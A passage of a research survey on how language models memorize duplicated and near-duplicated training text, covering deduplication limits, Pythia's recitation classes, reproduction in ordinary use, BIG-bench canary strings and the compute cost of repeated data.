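value of an altered copy = (ν − 1) / (10 − 1)
```

The subtractions remove the unaltered original, which is always present. For example, in one run with 10 of the 100 tokens replaced, the set had the same effect as 6.36 exact copies. The nine altered copies therefore contributed as much as 5.36 exact ones, or 0.60 each.

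The table gives averages over five runs with GPT-Neo 1.3B, in which each replacement was a word that fitted the context reasonably well.

| Tokens replaced out of 100 | AUC for the original passage | Value of an altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 75 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0 |

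So two copies with a tenth of their tokens changed increase memorization more than one exact copy does. The results for three other small models, from Google, Microsoft and Meta, were similar.

The figure most often quoted from this work is 0.8, because the paper's abstract puts the contribution of altered copies at "as much as 0.8 of an exact duplicate". In the replacement experiment, this value corresponds to changing about 5 tokens in 100. With 10 tokens changed, the values for the four models were between 0.60 and 0.65. Ntumba (2026), in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, a news article from Imperial College London, gives 60–80% for text with 10% of its content modified. The paper gives the same range for ten edits of any kind, including insertions and reordering. The lower end of that range is the better guide for a templated page with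 a tenth of its words changed.

The score measures how easily a test can detect that the model saw a passage, so a value of 0.8 also does not mean an 80% chance of recitation. When Shilov and colleagues prompted GPT-Neo 1.3B with the first 50 tokens of each of the 100 inserted passages, it completed only 4 exactly, even after training on ten exact copies of each. A model twice the size completed 5.

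Altered copies still brought the output closer to the original. The larger model's continuations had an average BLEU score (a measure of word overlap from 0 to 1) of 0.06 after a single copy, 0.17 after one exact copy and nine copies with 10 changed tokens each, and 0.31 after ten exact copies.

Copies of a template always differ in the same places. Shilov and colleagues found that it made little difference to memorization whether the changes were in the same positions in every copy or in different ones. Removing tokens from the beginning or end of a passage reduced memorization less than removing the same number from throughout it. When they cut passages into 20-token pieces and scattered the pieces separately through the training data, the pieces still had 0.48 of the effect of exact copies, although the model was probably never trained on two neighbouring pieces together.

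If the experiment's findings apply to product pages, a model that trains on Pike & Daughter's page for the 1-litre kettle also learns much of the page for the 1.7-litre one.

### Near-copies in deduplicated data

Shilov and colleagues looked for such copies in SlimPajama, a training set of 627 billion tokens. Its makers had already removed near-duplicate documents, which made up 49.6% of the original data by size. But more than 50 million sequences of 100 tokens still occurred at least 100 times each, and more than 30,000 occurred at least 10,000 times. The earlier step missed these repeats because it compared only whole documents. Many of the sequences probably overlap, since a 500-token licence contains 401 sequences of that length.

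The researchers then picked 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each and searched for altered versions, counting each inserted, deleted or replaced token as one edit. On average, a sequence had about 3,000 additional versions within 10 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. These are estimates from a scan of 5% of the dataset. They would be far too high for ordinary prose, because the chosen sequences were already highly repeated, as boilerplate is by definition. The examples included software licences with small formatting differences and Wikipedia articles about French communes, which share a template and differ only in the name and a few facts.

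If each of the 3,000 closest versions is worth 0.6 to 0.8 of an exact copy, together they add the equivalent of 1,800 to 2,400 exact copies, more than the 1,000 that an exact search would find. This estimate is rough because the experiments behind those values used ten copies, not thousands.

Shilov and colleagues checked these values on real text by repeating the training experiment with 50 sequences from SlimPajama and their altered versions. A version with up to 10 edits counted as 0.71 of an exact copy, one with 21 to 30 edits as 0.67, and one with 41 to 50 edits as 0.32. The 0.67 is well above the 0.40 to 0.45 found for 20 to 25 random replacements, probably because edits in real text are bunched together, for instance where one page has an extra clause or a longer product name, which leaves long stretches unchanged.

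Removing repeated passages catches only some of these versions. It usually requires a match of at least 50 tokens, and two well-placed changes can leave a 100-token passage with no match that long. Shilov and colleagues estimate that with this minimum, about 2,500 versions within 20 edits of each sequence would remain, and about 6,000 within 30 edits. A 20-token minimum would catch more, but it would also delete much more useful text.

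### Wording and meaning

In these experiments, shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. Copies with ten words replaced by random ones, which usually produced nonsense, were worth 0.54, not far below the 0.65 for replacements that made sense. Full paraphrases were worth less than either. Shilov and colleagues had three language models rewrite the passages, and paraphrases were worth more when they shared more four-token runs with the original, out of a possible 97.

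| Model that wrote the paraphrases | Four-token runs kept | Value of a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 | 0.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 29 | 0.34 |

Shilov and colleagues note that their models were small and that they added the passages in a short period of extra training, so large models trained from scratch might behave differently. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that they do. It reports that as models become more capable, texts with the same meaning, such as translations, act increasingly like exact duplicates in training.

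The effect of altering copies also depends on what the model is supposed to remember. Wei and colleagues trained additional Hubble models on reworded versions of the biographies. When prompted with only a name, the 8-billion-parameter version recalled personal details more accurately than the model trained on exact copies, at least when there were many copies. Rewording seems to have helped it learn the facts separately from any one sentence. Training on reworded exam questions, however, did not help the model answer the originals.

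For most boilerplate, the problem is memorization of the exact wording, so the Imperial experiments are the more relevant test. Contact details in a footer are an exception, because a model that has seen them in many different sentences may reproduce them in a new one.

### Deleting every match

If altered copies help a model memorize a passage, deleting only the exact copies may not prevent memorization. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* describes a direct test of this. The researchers trained a model and collected texts that it could complete word for word. They then deleted the training examples that shared a run of *n* tokens with those texts and trained a new model from scratch on the rest.

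The new model could still complete some of the texts. Some of these had near-duplicates that survived the deletion, while others shared only short runs with the remaining data. Lowering *n* catches more of these cases, but very short runs also occur in unrelated writing. The researchers concluded that no single value of *n* satisfactorily defines whether a text is in the training data.

In the reverse experiment, researchers started with a text they wanted a model to produce and made altered versions of it, for example by dropping tokens or changing capital letters, until no version contained a long run of the original. A model trained on these versions could complete the original, which was not in its training data.

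Cooper and colleagues' objection about surviving near-duplicates makes little difference to anyone trying to remove boilerplate. A model can piece together a particular cookie notice from the variants left in the data, whether or not we count it as having trained on that notice.

### Predicting memorization before fine-tuning

Copies also affect what models memorize during fine-tuning, when developers train a finished model further on a smaller dataset. These datasets are small enough to inspect, so it would help to know in advance which texts the model will memorize. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned three small models on six kinds of text, using a million 128-token sequences each time. They counted a sequence as memorized if the model, given its first 50 tokens, correctly produced the next 50, and they excluded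 sequences the model could already complete before fine-tuning. For one of the models, Pythia, the memorized share ranged from 0.015% for general web pages to 4.6% for emails from the energy company Enron.

Borkar and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict which sequences a model would memorize. Using only the number of duplicates and how far the text can be compressed, it reached an AUC of about 0.95 on chatbot conversations for all three models, and about 0.88 on the Enron emails for two of them. An AUC of 0.95 means that the classifier ranks a memorized sequence above an unmemorized one 95% of the time. They take this as a sign that duplicated and templated text accounts for much of the memorization in conversations and emails.

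Text repeated across otherwise different sequences also affected memorization. To separate this effect from that of difficulty, Borkar and colleagues matched each memorized sequence with others that were about equally hard for the model to predict and that it had learned about equally fast from a single training step. They counted how often the eight-token runs in the last 50 tokens of each sequence occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. The table gives median counts for sequences that Pythia learned at a moderate speed.

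| Fine-tuning data | Memorized sequences | Matched sequences not memorized |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | 13,000 | 298 |
| Mathematical web pages | 3,300 | 21 |
| Chatbot conversations | 5,100 | 105 |
| General web pages | 72 | 26 |
| Older books | 51 | 9 |
| Enron emails | 7,200 | 14,200 |

The emails are the only exception. Borkar and colleagues attribute this to headers, disclaimers and forwarded text, which give almost every email many short runs in common with others, whether or not the model memorizes it. When they counted runs of 32 tokens, the memorized emails again had more overlap. In a dataset full of boilerplate, short matches are therefore a poor guide to what a model will recite, and longer ones are better.

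Larger models memorized more here as well. Across five Qwen models fine-tuned on the same data, the memorized share grew in proportion to model size raised to a power between 0.39 and 0.83, depending on the dataset. At those rates, the share would be about 4 to 16 times as large for the largest model (14 billion parameters) as for the smallest (0.5 billion). The largest model memorized 93 to 95% of the sequences that the smallest had memorized.

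Duplication explains only part of memorization. After Borkar and colleagues removed exact and near duplicates from their classifier's data, the classifier could still predict Pythia's memorization with an AUC of at least 0.90 on every dataset. It relied mainly on how predictable each sequence was to the original model and how quickly the model learned it. Deleting the 10% of code that the classifier rated most at risk of memorization cut memorization in one of the Qwen models from 3.72% to 1.87%, whereas deleting a random 10% lowered it only to 3.65%.

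## What Pythia models recite

There is a public list of the training text memorized by Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) compiled it for *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* by checking which training passages the models could continue word for word. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, by Prashanth and another group of colleagues, sorts these passages into three classes. More than four fifths of the passages have at least six copies in the training data, and the prose among those is largely website boilerplate, scripture, licences and legal text.

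### How the list came about

Compiling such a list requires the complete training data. Pythia's training data, the Pile, is public, and so is the order in which the models were trained on it. Biderman and colleagues prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of each 2,048-token training sequence and counted the passage as memorized if greedy decoding produced the next 32 tokens exactly.

Running a model over all its training data takes about a third as much compute as training it, so the test covered only the first 64 tokens of each sequence, or 3% of the text. Many passages on the list start mid-sentence, so the tested portions don't seem to come only from the openings of pages.

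Prashanth and colleagues used the lists for seven models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, leaving out the 160-million-parameter model because its list looked anomalous. All seven were trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, which apparently still contained thousands of copies of some passages. The largest model had memorized 1.87 million passages, a little over 1% of the 146 million sequences in its training run.

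The list of passages that Pythia models recite depends to some extent on the computer used for the test. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) retested a sample of passages from the list, and 10 to 20% of them failed. Only a small fraction of the tokens differed, but one wrong token in 32 is enough for a passage to fail. The paper attributes the changed tokens to tiny numerical differences in hardware and software.

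### Three classes

The classes are named after ways people remember things. People recite what they have heard many times, reconstruct what follows a pattern, and occasionally recollect something they came across only once. The examples are from the Pile.

| Class | Rule | Example | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation | At least 6 copies | A blog's summary of itself as "just a regular guy's view of life, food, cocktails, fitness, and fun" | 52 |
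| Reconstruction | Fewer copies, and the text repeats or counts upward | The numbers from 181 to 202 | 2 |
| Recollection | Everything else | An encyclopedia entry on the Israeli settlement of Revava | 2 |

Besides the blog, Prashanth and colleagues' examples of recited prose include a Bible passage with 175 copies and part of a court opinion with 86. Recited code is mostly HTML, CSS and JavaScript that many websites share. One sample, a list of standard Java methods like those repeated on documentation pages, has 18,963 copies. In all three classes, the models were more likely to memorize code than prose. The descriptions of what the models recite come from reading samples. Nobody has published the share of each type, so it is unclear how much of the recited text is boilerplate.

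The three classes grow at different rates as models get larger. The percentages below follow from the published counts.

| Parameters | Memorized passages | Recitation | Reconstruction | Recollection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 411,000 | 88.1% | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| 410 million | 811,000 | 85.2% | 5.7% | 9.2% |
| 1 billion | 1.03 million | 85.1% | 4.8% | 10.2% |
| 2.8 billion | 1.36 million | 84.2% | 3.9% | 11.9% |
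| 6.9 billion | 1.68 million | 84.3% | 3.2% | 12.5% |
| 12 billion | 1.87 million | 83.7% | 2.9% | 13.3% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the number of recited passages rose about fourfold and the number of recollected passages more than thirteenfold. The number of reconstructed passages less than doubled, presumably because a small model can already continue a counting sequence.

Prashanth and colleagues report that recollection rises from 4.49% to 11.34%, the figure for the largest model, but the counts printed beside that figure give 13.35%. The same error affects a second finding. They report that reconstruction increased suddenly late in the training of the 12-billion-parameter model, from 3.01% of memorized passages to 4.10%, and suggest that the model had a breakthrough in learning more complex templates. By their own counts, the final share is 2.95%, so reconstruction did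 not increase.

What a small model memorizes is also a poor guide to what a large one does. Biderman and colleagues found that the 12-billion-parameter model had memorized 95.6% of the sequences that the 70-million-parameter model had, but those sequences made up only 19.7% of the larger model's total.

### Perplexity and heavily copied text

Low perplexity is usually a good sign that a model has memorized a passage. To see how this changes with the number of copies, Prashanth and colleagues compared the perplexities of memorized and unmemorized passages in the largest model. The two groups differed most at six copies, so the researchers set the cutoff for recitation there. For heavily copied passages, the perplexities were almost the same.

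This is probably because heavily copied text is easy to predict whether or not the model gets every token right. Suppose half the web's cookie notices say "this site" and half say "our site", and the model gives one wording a probability of 55% and the other 45%. If it is certain of the other 31 tokens, the first version passes the test with a perplexity of 1.02, while the second fails with 1.03. A perplexity that low would stand out in a rare passage, because most rare text is hard to predict.

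Prashanth and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each class to see what makes memorization more likely. They found that additional copies helped for rare passages but hardly at all for passages that already had six, and concluded that exposure beyond about five copies adds little. This seems to conflict with the GPT-Neo results, in which memorization kept rising up to hundreds of copies. But their statistical model also includes perplexity, which falls as copies accumulate, so the estimated effect of copy count excludes whatever perplexity already captures. The result is therefore weak evidence that a licence copied 10,000 times is no more likely to be memorized than one copied six times.

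Outside the reconstruction class, passages were also more likely to be memorized if the opening used as the prompt was unusual. A model can use an opening to retrieve a passage when the same text always follows it, but many different texts can follow a common opening.

### How well the classes hold up

The cutoff of six copies is partly a convention. Cutoffs just above one copy and just above ten predicted memorization about as well as six did. Sorting passages into the three classes first gave better predictions than treating them all alike, except that the predictions for rare passages included many false positives.

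A program classifies text as reconstruction only if it repeats exactly or contains numbers rising in equal steps, so it misses patterns that a person would spot at once. For example, one code sample classified as recollection is a function numbered 5 followed by the same function numbered 6. A templated shop page would not count as reconstruction either, because its prices and product names don't count upward. It would be classified as recitation or recollection, depending on how many pages had the same 32 tokens.

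Legal and religious texts are the most doubtful cases of recollection. The samples include a passage from the Gospel of Luke with four copies and part of a child custody ruling with two. Both kinds of text circulate in many slightly different versions, and Prashanth and colleagues suspect that an exact count misses the repetition because translations or paragraph numbers differ. Experiments by Shilov and colleagues support this, since altered copies caused much of the memorization that exact copies did. A Bible verse with four exact copies may have hundreds of near-duplicates. The Revava entry is also doubtful, because it reads like a template for articles about settlements and includes a sentence about the population with the number missing.

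Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) raise a similar doubt in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They read rare passages that a Pythia model had memorized and found four patterns that create the "illusion" that a model memorized a passage after seeing it once. They also inserted new passages during training to see how much a model retained from one copy. They consider it extremely unlikely that a model smaller than 6.9 billion parameters, trained with batches as large as Pythia's, could memorize an arbitrary passage from a single copy.

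If recollection were a separate process, it might leave its own traces inside the model. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, looked for them in Pythia's attention weights, which record how strongly the model draws on each earlier token as it processes the next. They trained small image-recognition networks to tell from these weights which class a passage belonged to, with unmemorized text as a fourth class. The networks did worst on recollection, with an F1 score of 64.7%. (F1 combines the share of a class that a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are correct.)

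A simpler scheme worked better. Its three classes are passages the model can largely guess from the prompt, other memorized passages, and unmemorized text, and its lowest score was 89.0%. The gap remains after adjusting for chance, which is needed because three classes are easier to tell apart than four, at 84% against 53% for the four-class scheme. Dentan and colleagues also found that attention patterns did not differ meaningfully between a licence with many copies and a rare string. They did not examine the model's other main component, the feed-forward layers, where a difference might still exist.

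Eichin and colleagues did find a difference during training, though not in the finished model. They estimated whether learning from other text would make a memorized passage harder or easier to predict. It mostly made recited passages harder to predict, starting early in training, but had about zero effect on recollected passages on average. They conclude that recited text needs its many copies because the rest of the data keeps overwriting it. The evidence comes from only 32 passages per class and from simulated training steps, but it fits the Hubble result that models forgot texts inserted only in the first quarter of training. If the conclusion holds for boilerplate in general, removing most copies of a text should let a model forget it.

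For boilerplate, distinguishing recitation from guessing probably matters more than distinguishing it from recollection. Neither the 32-token test nor the 50-token tests can separate recitation from guessing.

### Copying in ordinary use

Chatbot users don't normally paste in half a licence and ask for the rest, so Aerni, Rando and colleagues studied how models copy training data in response to ordinary requests (*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, 2025). They wrote or collected 3,696 prompts for 15 kinds of writing, such as travel blogs, satire, film reviews, tutorials and encyclopedia entries, and gave them to 2024 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google.

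The researchers did not have access to these models' training data, so they searched ten terabytes of web text for matches. They counted text as reproduced if it was part of an exact match of at least 50 characters (eight or nine words), and excluded anything the model could have copied from the prompt. Reproduced text made up about 7% of the output of Google's Gemini 1.5 models and just over 15% of that of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Encyclopedia entries averaged more than 27% reproduced text, while half the short stories contained no match. Overall rates were similar in logs of real conversations with older models.

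A match of 50 characters is weak evidence of memorization. Some matches were distinctive fragments found on only a few pages, but many were stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Two comparisons suggest that chance doesn't explain all the matches. The models reproduced almost twice as much text in news articles about events from before their training data ended as in articles about later events. They also reproduced more than people did. For stories and explanations, the typical human text had no match, while the median share of matching text was as high as 7.5% for some models.

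Film reviews were an exception, with a human average above 7%. Aerni and colleagues found that 122 of the 135 human reviews that overlapped most with the web were copies of older reviews or of text from other sites.

Long matches were rare. About 2.5% of the models' texts contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained a match of 1,000. When the researchers took the longest match from each of nine models, six contained code, including 1,024 characters of instructions for setting up a web server. Some of this was what programmers call boilerplate, code that everyone writes the same way. Instructing the models to avoid existing text cut the average for Meta's Llama 3.1 models from about 16% to 6%, but matches of 600 to 700 characters still occurred occasionally.

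None of the 15 tasks called for menus, cookie notices or licences, so the study does not show how often a model would recite them when they are relevant. Its results suggest that long recitation of any kind is unusual in ordinary writing tasks.

*Mimir* (2026) reports a similar result from an audit of a small model, with fewer than 2 billion parameters, whose training data is known. The auditors gave the model 1,000 ordinary prompts in Danish and English, searched 141 million training documents for its output, and found only two matches of 50 tokens or more. Fifty tokens is three or four times as long as 50 characters, so this does not contradict the higher rates for the commercial models, which were measured with the shorter threshold. Even when the auditors prompted the model with 50-token openings from its training sources, they found matches of at least 50 tokens in fewer than 0.02% of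 the documents from any source.

### The BIG-bench canary

The files of BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of tests for language models, contain a boilerplate notice with a unique string of hexadecimal digits, known as a canary string. Developers can search for the string and discard every document that contains it, so that their models don't train on the test questions. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that this works only if developers know about the string and act on it.

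Several models have nevertheless learned the string. The blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reproduce it, as could Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025. An earlier post by the same author, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 did so reliably and inferred that Google had probably trained it on a broad range of test data.

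The first part of that inference is sound. A model could not guess a long random string, so if it recites one without looking it up online, the string was in its training data, probably many times.

The second part is less certain, because the string also appears where there are no test questions. Blog posts about AI testing include it, and the makers of other tests have copied it into their own notices. Dave Orr, an AI product manager at Google, replied that the company does not filter by the string. It searches for the test questions instead, which should also catch copies that lack the notice. If that filter works, Gemini could have memorized the string without having trained on the tests. The post's author considers searching for questions the weaker method, because it misses any test Google didn't think to include. The two methods catch different documents, so there is a good case for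 using both.

Reciting a test's contents is stronger evidence that a model trained on the test than reciting its canary alone. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4*, a 2024 summary of someone else's experiment, reports that the base version of GPT-4 reproduced the canary and large portions of the code for some of 19 BIG-bench tasks, including one on simple arithmetic. This is hard to explain unless those files, or copies of them, were in the training data.

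A model that cannot produce the canary string may still have trained on the tests. The string is the same in every file, so a pipeline that deletes repeated lines, as C4's did, would keep it in one file and remove it from the others. The questions in those other files would stay in the data, and a later search for the string would miss them. Developers can avoid this by searching for canaries before they remove repeated text.

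Some newer tests also use the string to detect leaks. *AgentFairBench* (2026) attaches one string to every item in an unpublished set of questions and publishes the same string with its public set. The paper argues that if a model reproduces the string although its developers never had access to the public files, the private questions must have leaked. The developers' lack of access is difficult to establish, because any crawl of the web might have picked up the public files or a page quoting them. A different string for each set would be more informative.

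Another option is to keep the questions from developers altogether. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial of this approach with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and others. Outside testers run confidential questions on a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a cryptographically sealed environment, so that the questions cannot end up in later training data.

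## What repeated text costs in capability

Every copy of a licence in the training data takes up training time that another text could have used, and storing the licence may take up some of the model's capacity, though memorizing it does not by itself make the model worse at other things. Researchers measure the effect of repetition by training models on data with different amounts of it and comparing their loss on new text. Repeating a whole dataset a few times does little harm, but showing a small model the same few thousand pages 155 times can waste a third of its training compute. These experiments repeat ordinary documents, which are educational web pages in the two most detailed cases, so applying the results to cookie notices takes some inference.

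### A small sample repeated many times

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published the first controlled results in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022). They trained models of up to about a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, mostly filtered web pages and books. In the main experiment, 90% of the tokens came from text that appeared once, and the other 10% came from a small random sample of the same data, repeated many times. They kept the 10% share fixed and varied the size of the sample, so the repeats could be a billion tokens shown 10 times or 10 million shown 1,000 times.

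The models did worst at a moderate number of repeats. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when 100 million tokens, or 0.1% of the data, were shown 100 times. It then predicted new text about as well as a model half its size trained without repeats. At about 1,200 repeats the damage was smaller, and a model with a billion parameters performed like one 80% of its size.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest an explanation based on rough arithmetic. A model with 800 million parameters typically has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and one with 400 million about 2.2. Text that a model has fully memorized has a loss of zero. Suppose that memorizing the repeated tenth of the data uses up half the larger model's capacity:

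```
without memorizing:  1.0 × 2.0            = 2.00
with memorizing:     0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0  = 1.98
```

Training lowers the average loss, so it favours memorizing the repeated text, even though this makes the model worse at the other 90% of the text. This trade-off arises only at middling repeat counts, because a large sample shown a few times is too much to memorize, and a tiny sample shown thousands of times takes very little capacity to memorize. The timing supports this explanation, because the damage peaked at about the point where the loss on the repeated text approached zero.

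Repetition also damaged the models' ability to copy from the prompt. Parts of the network called induction heads help predict a name that has already appeared in a text by finding the earlier appearance and copying what followed. To test this ability, the researchers gave models the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* eleven times in a row. When only 3% of training tokens were repeated, at the number of repeats that did the most damage, some models copied only as well as models a third their size, although on ordinary text they performed like models at most 15% smaller. In a very small model trained with 10% repeats, the probability of completing "Pot" as "Potters" late in the paragraph was below 4%, compared with over 97% for a similar model trained without repeats.

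The induction heads in these models were also worse at finding the right earlier token. That fits the idea that memorization displaced them, but it is only a correlation. The researchers checked whether the induction head in a two-layer model was less active or whether other heads interfered with it, and they found no clear evidence of either.

### A whole dataset repeated a few times

A year later, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) reported in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that repetition was nearly harmless. They trained more than 400 models on subsets of C4, with each model repeating its entire subset. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained on 44 billion tokens for four passes ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens for one pass. Repeating the data for up to about four passes also made no significant difference on 19 language tasks.

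They summarized their results in a formula for how much fresh text a repeated dataset is worth, where *U* is the number of unique tokens and *R* the number of passes after the first:

```
effective tokens = U + U × 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))
```

By this formula, four passes over the same text help about as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and 16 passes help about as much as one pass over 10.5 times as much. Further passes never raise this figure above 16.

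A known flaw of the formula is that extra passes can never raise the predicted loss. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise in some of their own runs but left this out of the formula, expecting that suitable training settings could prevent it. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) instead count repeated tokens as fresh and add a penalty for repetition to the predicted loss. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to *R* × *N* / *U*, where *N* is the number of parameters, so each extra pass adds more to the predicted loss when the model is larger or the dataset is smaller. They tested a more flexible version by training the model that each formula predicted to be best for 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute. With their formula, this was a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes,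 which reached a perplexity of 17.7. With the older formula, it was a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven passes, which reached 19.3.

The same ratio helps reconcile the two earlier studies. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, call it *z*. Across models with 23 to 361 million parameters, they found that it accounted for nearly all the variation in how much repeating a whole dataset harmed performance. The table gives *z* for the text that each study repeated.

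| Study | Parameters | Unique tokens repeated | Times shown | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 billion | 44 billion | 4 | 0.6 |
| Hernandez and colleagues | 800 million | 100 million | 100 | 792 |

The first model had about five unique tokens per parameter and was trained on each one four times, too little exposure to memorize much of the text. The second had eight parameters for every repeated token and was trained on each of those tokens a hundred times. The two results therefore come from very different amounts of repetition, even though only a tenth of the second model's training tokens were repeated.

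However, *z* does not explain why the damage shrinks again at very high repeat counts, because *z* keeps growing as the same number of repeated tokens comes from less text. Chai and Xiong also repeated only part of the data in some runs, but never more than 32 times, so their formula for that case does not cover repeat counts high enough for the damage to shrink.

### Compute-equivalent loss

Hernandez and colleagues expressed damage as a reduction in model size and gave every model 100 billion tokens. Developers usually think in terms of compute and give larger models more text. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on those terms in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*. They trained six sizes of model, from 34 to 344 million parameters, and used 20 training tokens per parameter as the standard amount, a common rule for minimizing loss with a given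 amount of compute. The text came from FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, a deduplicated collection of web pages filtered for educational content.

As before, 10% of the tokens were repeats. The researchers chose whole documents at random, inserted each one the same number of times and shuffled the result. They tested the models on about 150 million tokens from other documents. For the largest model, the worst repeat count was about 155:

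```
training tokens:         20 × 344 million     = 6.88 billion
repeated tokens:         10% of 6.88 billion  = 688 million
unique tokens repeated:  688 million / 155    = 4.4 million
```

Repeating 4.4 million tokens of text, enough for a few thousand web pages, reduced the model's capability in a training run of nearly seven billion tokens. The repeats took up 688 million tokens in total. Filling those 688 million tokens with more pages repeated less often, or fewer pages repeated more often, generally did less damage.

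To express the damage in compute, the researchers first trained models of all six sizes without repeats and fitted a curve to their losses:

```
loss = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317)
```

Here *C* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For a model trained with repeats, the curve gives the compute that would have reached the same loss without them. The compute-equivalent loss is the share of compute wasted:

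```
compute-equivalent loss = 1 − (compute needed without repeats / compute used)
```

The 344-million-parameter model used about 1.4 × 10^19 operations. For that amount of compute, the curve for training without repeats gives a loss of 2.93. With the worst repetition, the model's loss was about 3.01. The difference is less than 3%, but the curve is so flat that a run without repeats would reach 3.01 with 67% of the compute. The compute-equivalent loss is therefore 0.33.

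The table gives the figure for all six models. The repeat counts come from a formula the researchers fitted to all their results, so they differ slightly from the individual measurements.

| Parameters | Worst repeat count (fitted) | Unique tokens repeated | Compute-equivalent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 1,360 | 50,000 | 0.19 |
| 48 million | 980 | 98,000 | 0.19 |
| 63 million | 750 | 170,000 | 0.21 |
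| 93 million | 520 | 360,000 | 0.21 |
| 153 million | 320 | 950,000 | 0.26 |
| 344 million | 150 | 4.7 million | 0.33 |

If the repeated tokens had taught the models nothing, the waste would have been about 10%. At the worst repeat counts, it was two to three times that, so these models would have done better without the repeated pages.

The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers ran each setting once and fitted the curve's three constants to only six data points. They consider the peak well established, since it appeared at every model size and with shorter and longer training. Across 25 combinations of model size and training length, the most harmful repeat count raised the loss by 1.0 to 4.2%.

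### Why the damage peaks

Chudnovsky and colleagues investigated whether the peak was specific to language models by analysing a much simpler system, a linear regression that has data on only some of the features that determine the answer.

Suppose a regression estimates house prices from size and age but has no data on condition. Over thousands of different houses, the effects of good and bad condition roughly cancel out. If one large, run-down house appears in the data a hundred times, its low price counts a hundred times, and the regression will underestimate the price of other large houses.

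For a regression trained on some examples that appear once and others that appear *r* times, the expected loss on new examples is

```
test loss = b × [1 + tr( (U + rD)^(−1) (U + r²D) (U + rD)^(−1) )]
```

The matrices *U* and *D* summarize the known features of the unique and the repeated examples, *b* measures how much the unknown features matter, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The *r*² term is important because errors from *r* copies of one house are identical, so the variance of their sum grows in proportion to *r*². If the houses were different, their errors would partly cancel and the variance would grow in proportion to *r*.

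The formula becomes simpler if there are many more unique examples (*n*) than known features (*m*) and only a few of the examples repeat. For a fixed total number of repeated rows, the extra loss is then roughly proportional to

```
a / (1 + a)²,  where a = r × m / n
```

The damage is greatest when *a* equals 1, and about a third as large when the repeat count is ten times lower or higher. When *a* is small, the copies have too little weight to shift the estimates. When it is large, the regression already fits each repeated house almost exactly, so further copies of that house do no more harm. Because the total is fixed, more copies of each house also mean fewer repeated houses.

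A peak can therefore arise without anything specific to language models, but the regression does not explain where the peak lies. In this simplified version, the worst repeat count depends only on the ratio of examples to features. The language models all had 20 tokens per parameter, yet their worst repeat count fell from about 1,400 to 155 as model size increased. Chudnovsky and colleagues call the regression a toy model and make no numerical predictions from it.

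### Extrapolating to larger models

The formula behind the repeat counts in the table is a power law:

```
worst repeat count = 2.31 × 10^10 × N^(−0.96)
```

A model ten times as large has a worst repeat count about nine times lower. At 62 billion parameters the formula gives a repeat count of 1, which means no repetition, and for larger models it gives less than 1, which is impossible. This happens because the worst amount of unique text grows almost with the square of model size, while the number of repeated tokens, fixed at 10% of the training data, grows only in proportion to model size. Chudnovsky and colleagues therefore take the formula as a sign that the capacity to memorize grows faster than compute, and do not use it to predict results for very large models. Their fit doesn't quite support that claim, because the worst amount of unique text grows as compute to the power 0.93, which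 is slightly slower than compute but faster than the number of training tokens.

Even without the impossible values, 62 billion parameters would be a long extrapolation, because it is 180 times the size of the largest model tested. Hernandez and colleagues made a similar extrapolation in 2022, which suggested that showing text just twice could significantly damage models with hundreds of billions of parameters. They expected the real effect to be milder, because such models train on more than 100 billion tokens.

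The amount of unique text also affects whether larger models tolerate less repetition. When Chai and Xiong trained models on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. When they increased the unique text in proportion to model size, the best number stayed at about 4 for web pages.

### Different wording, same meaning

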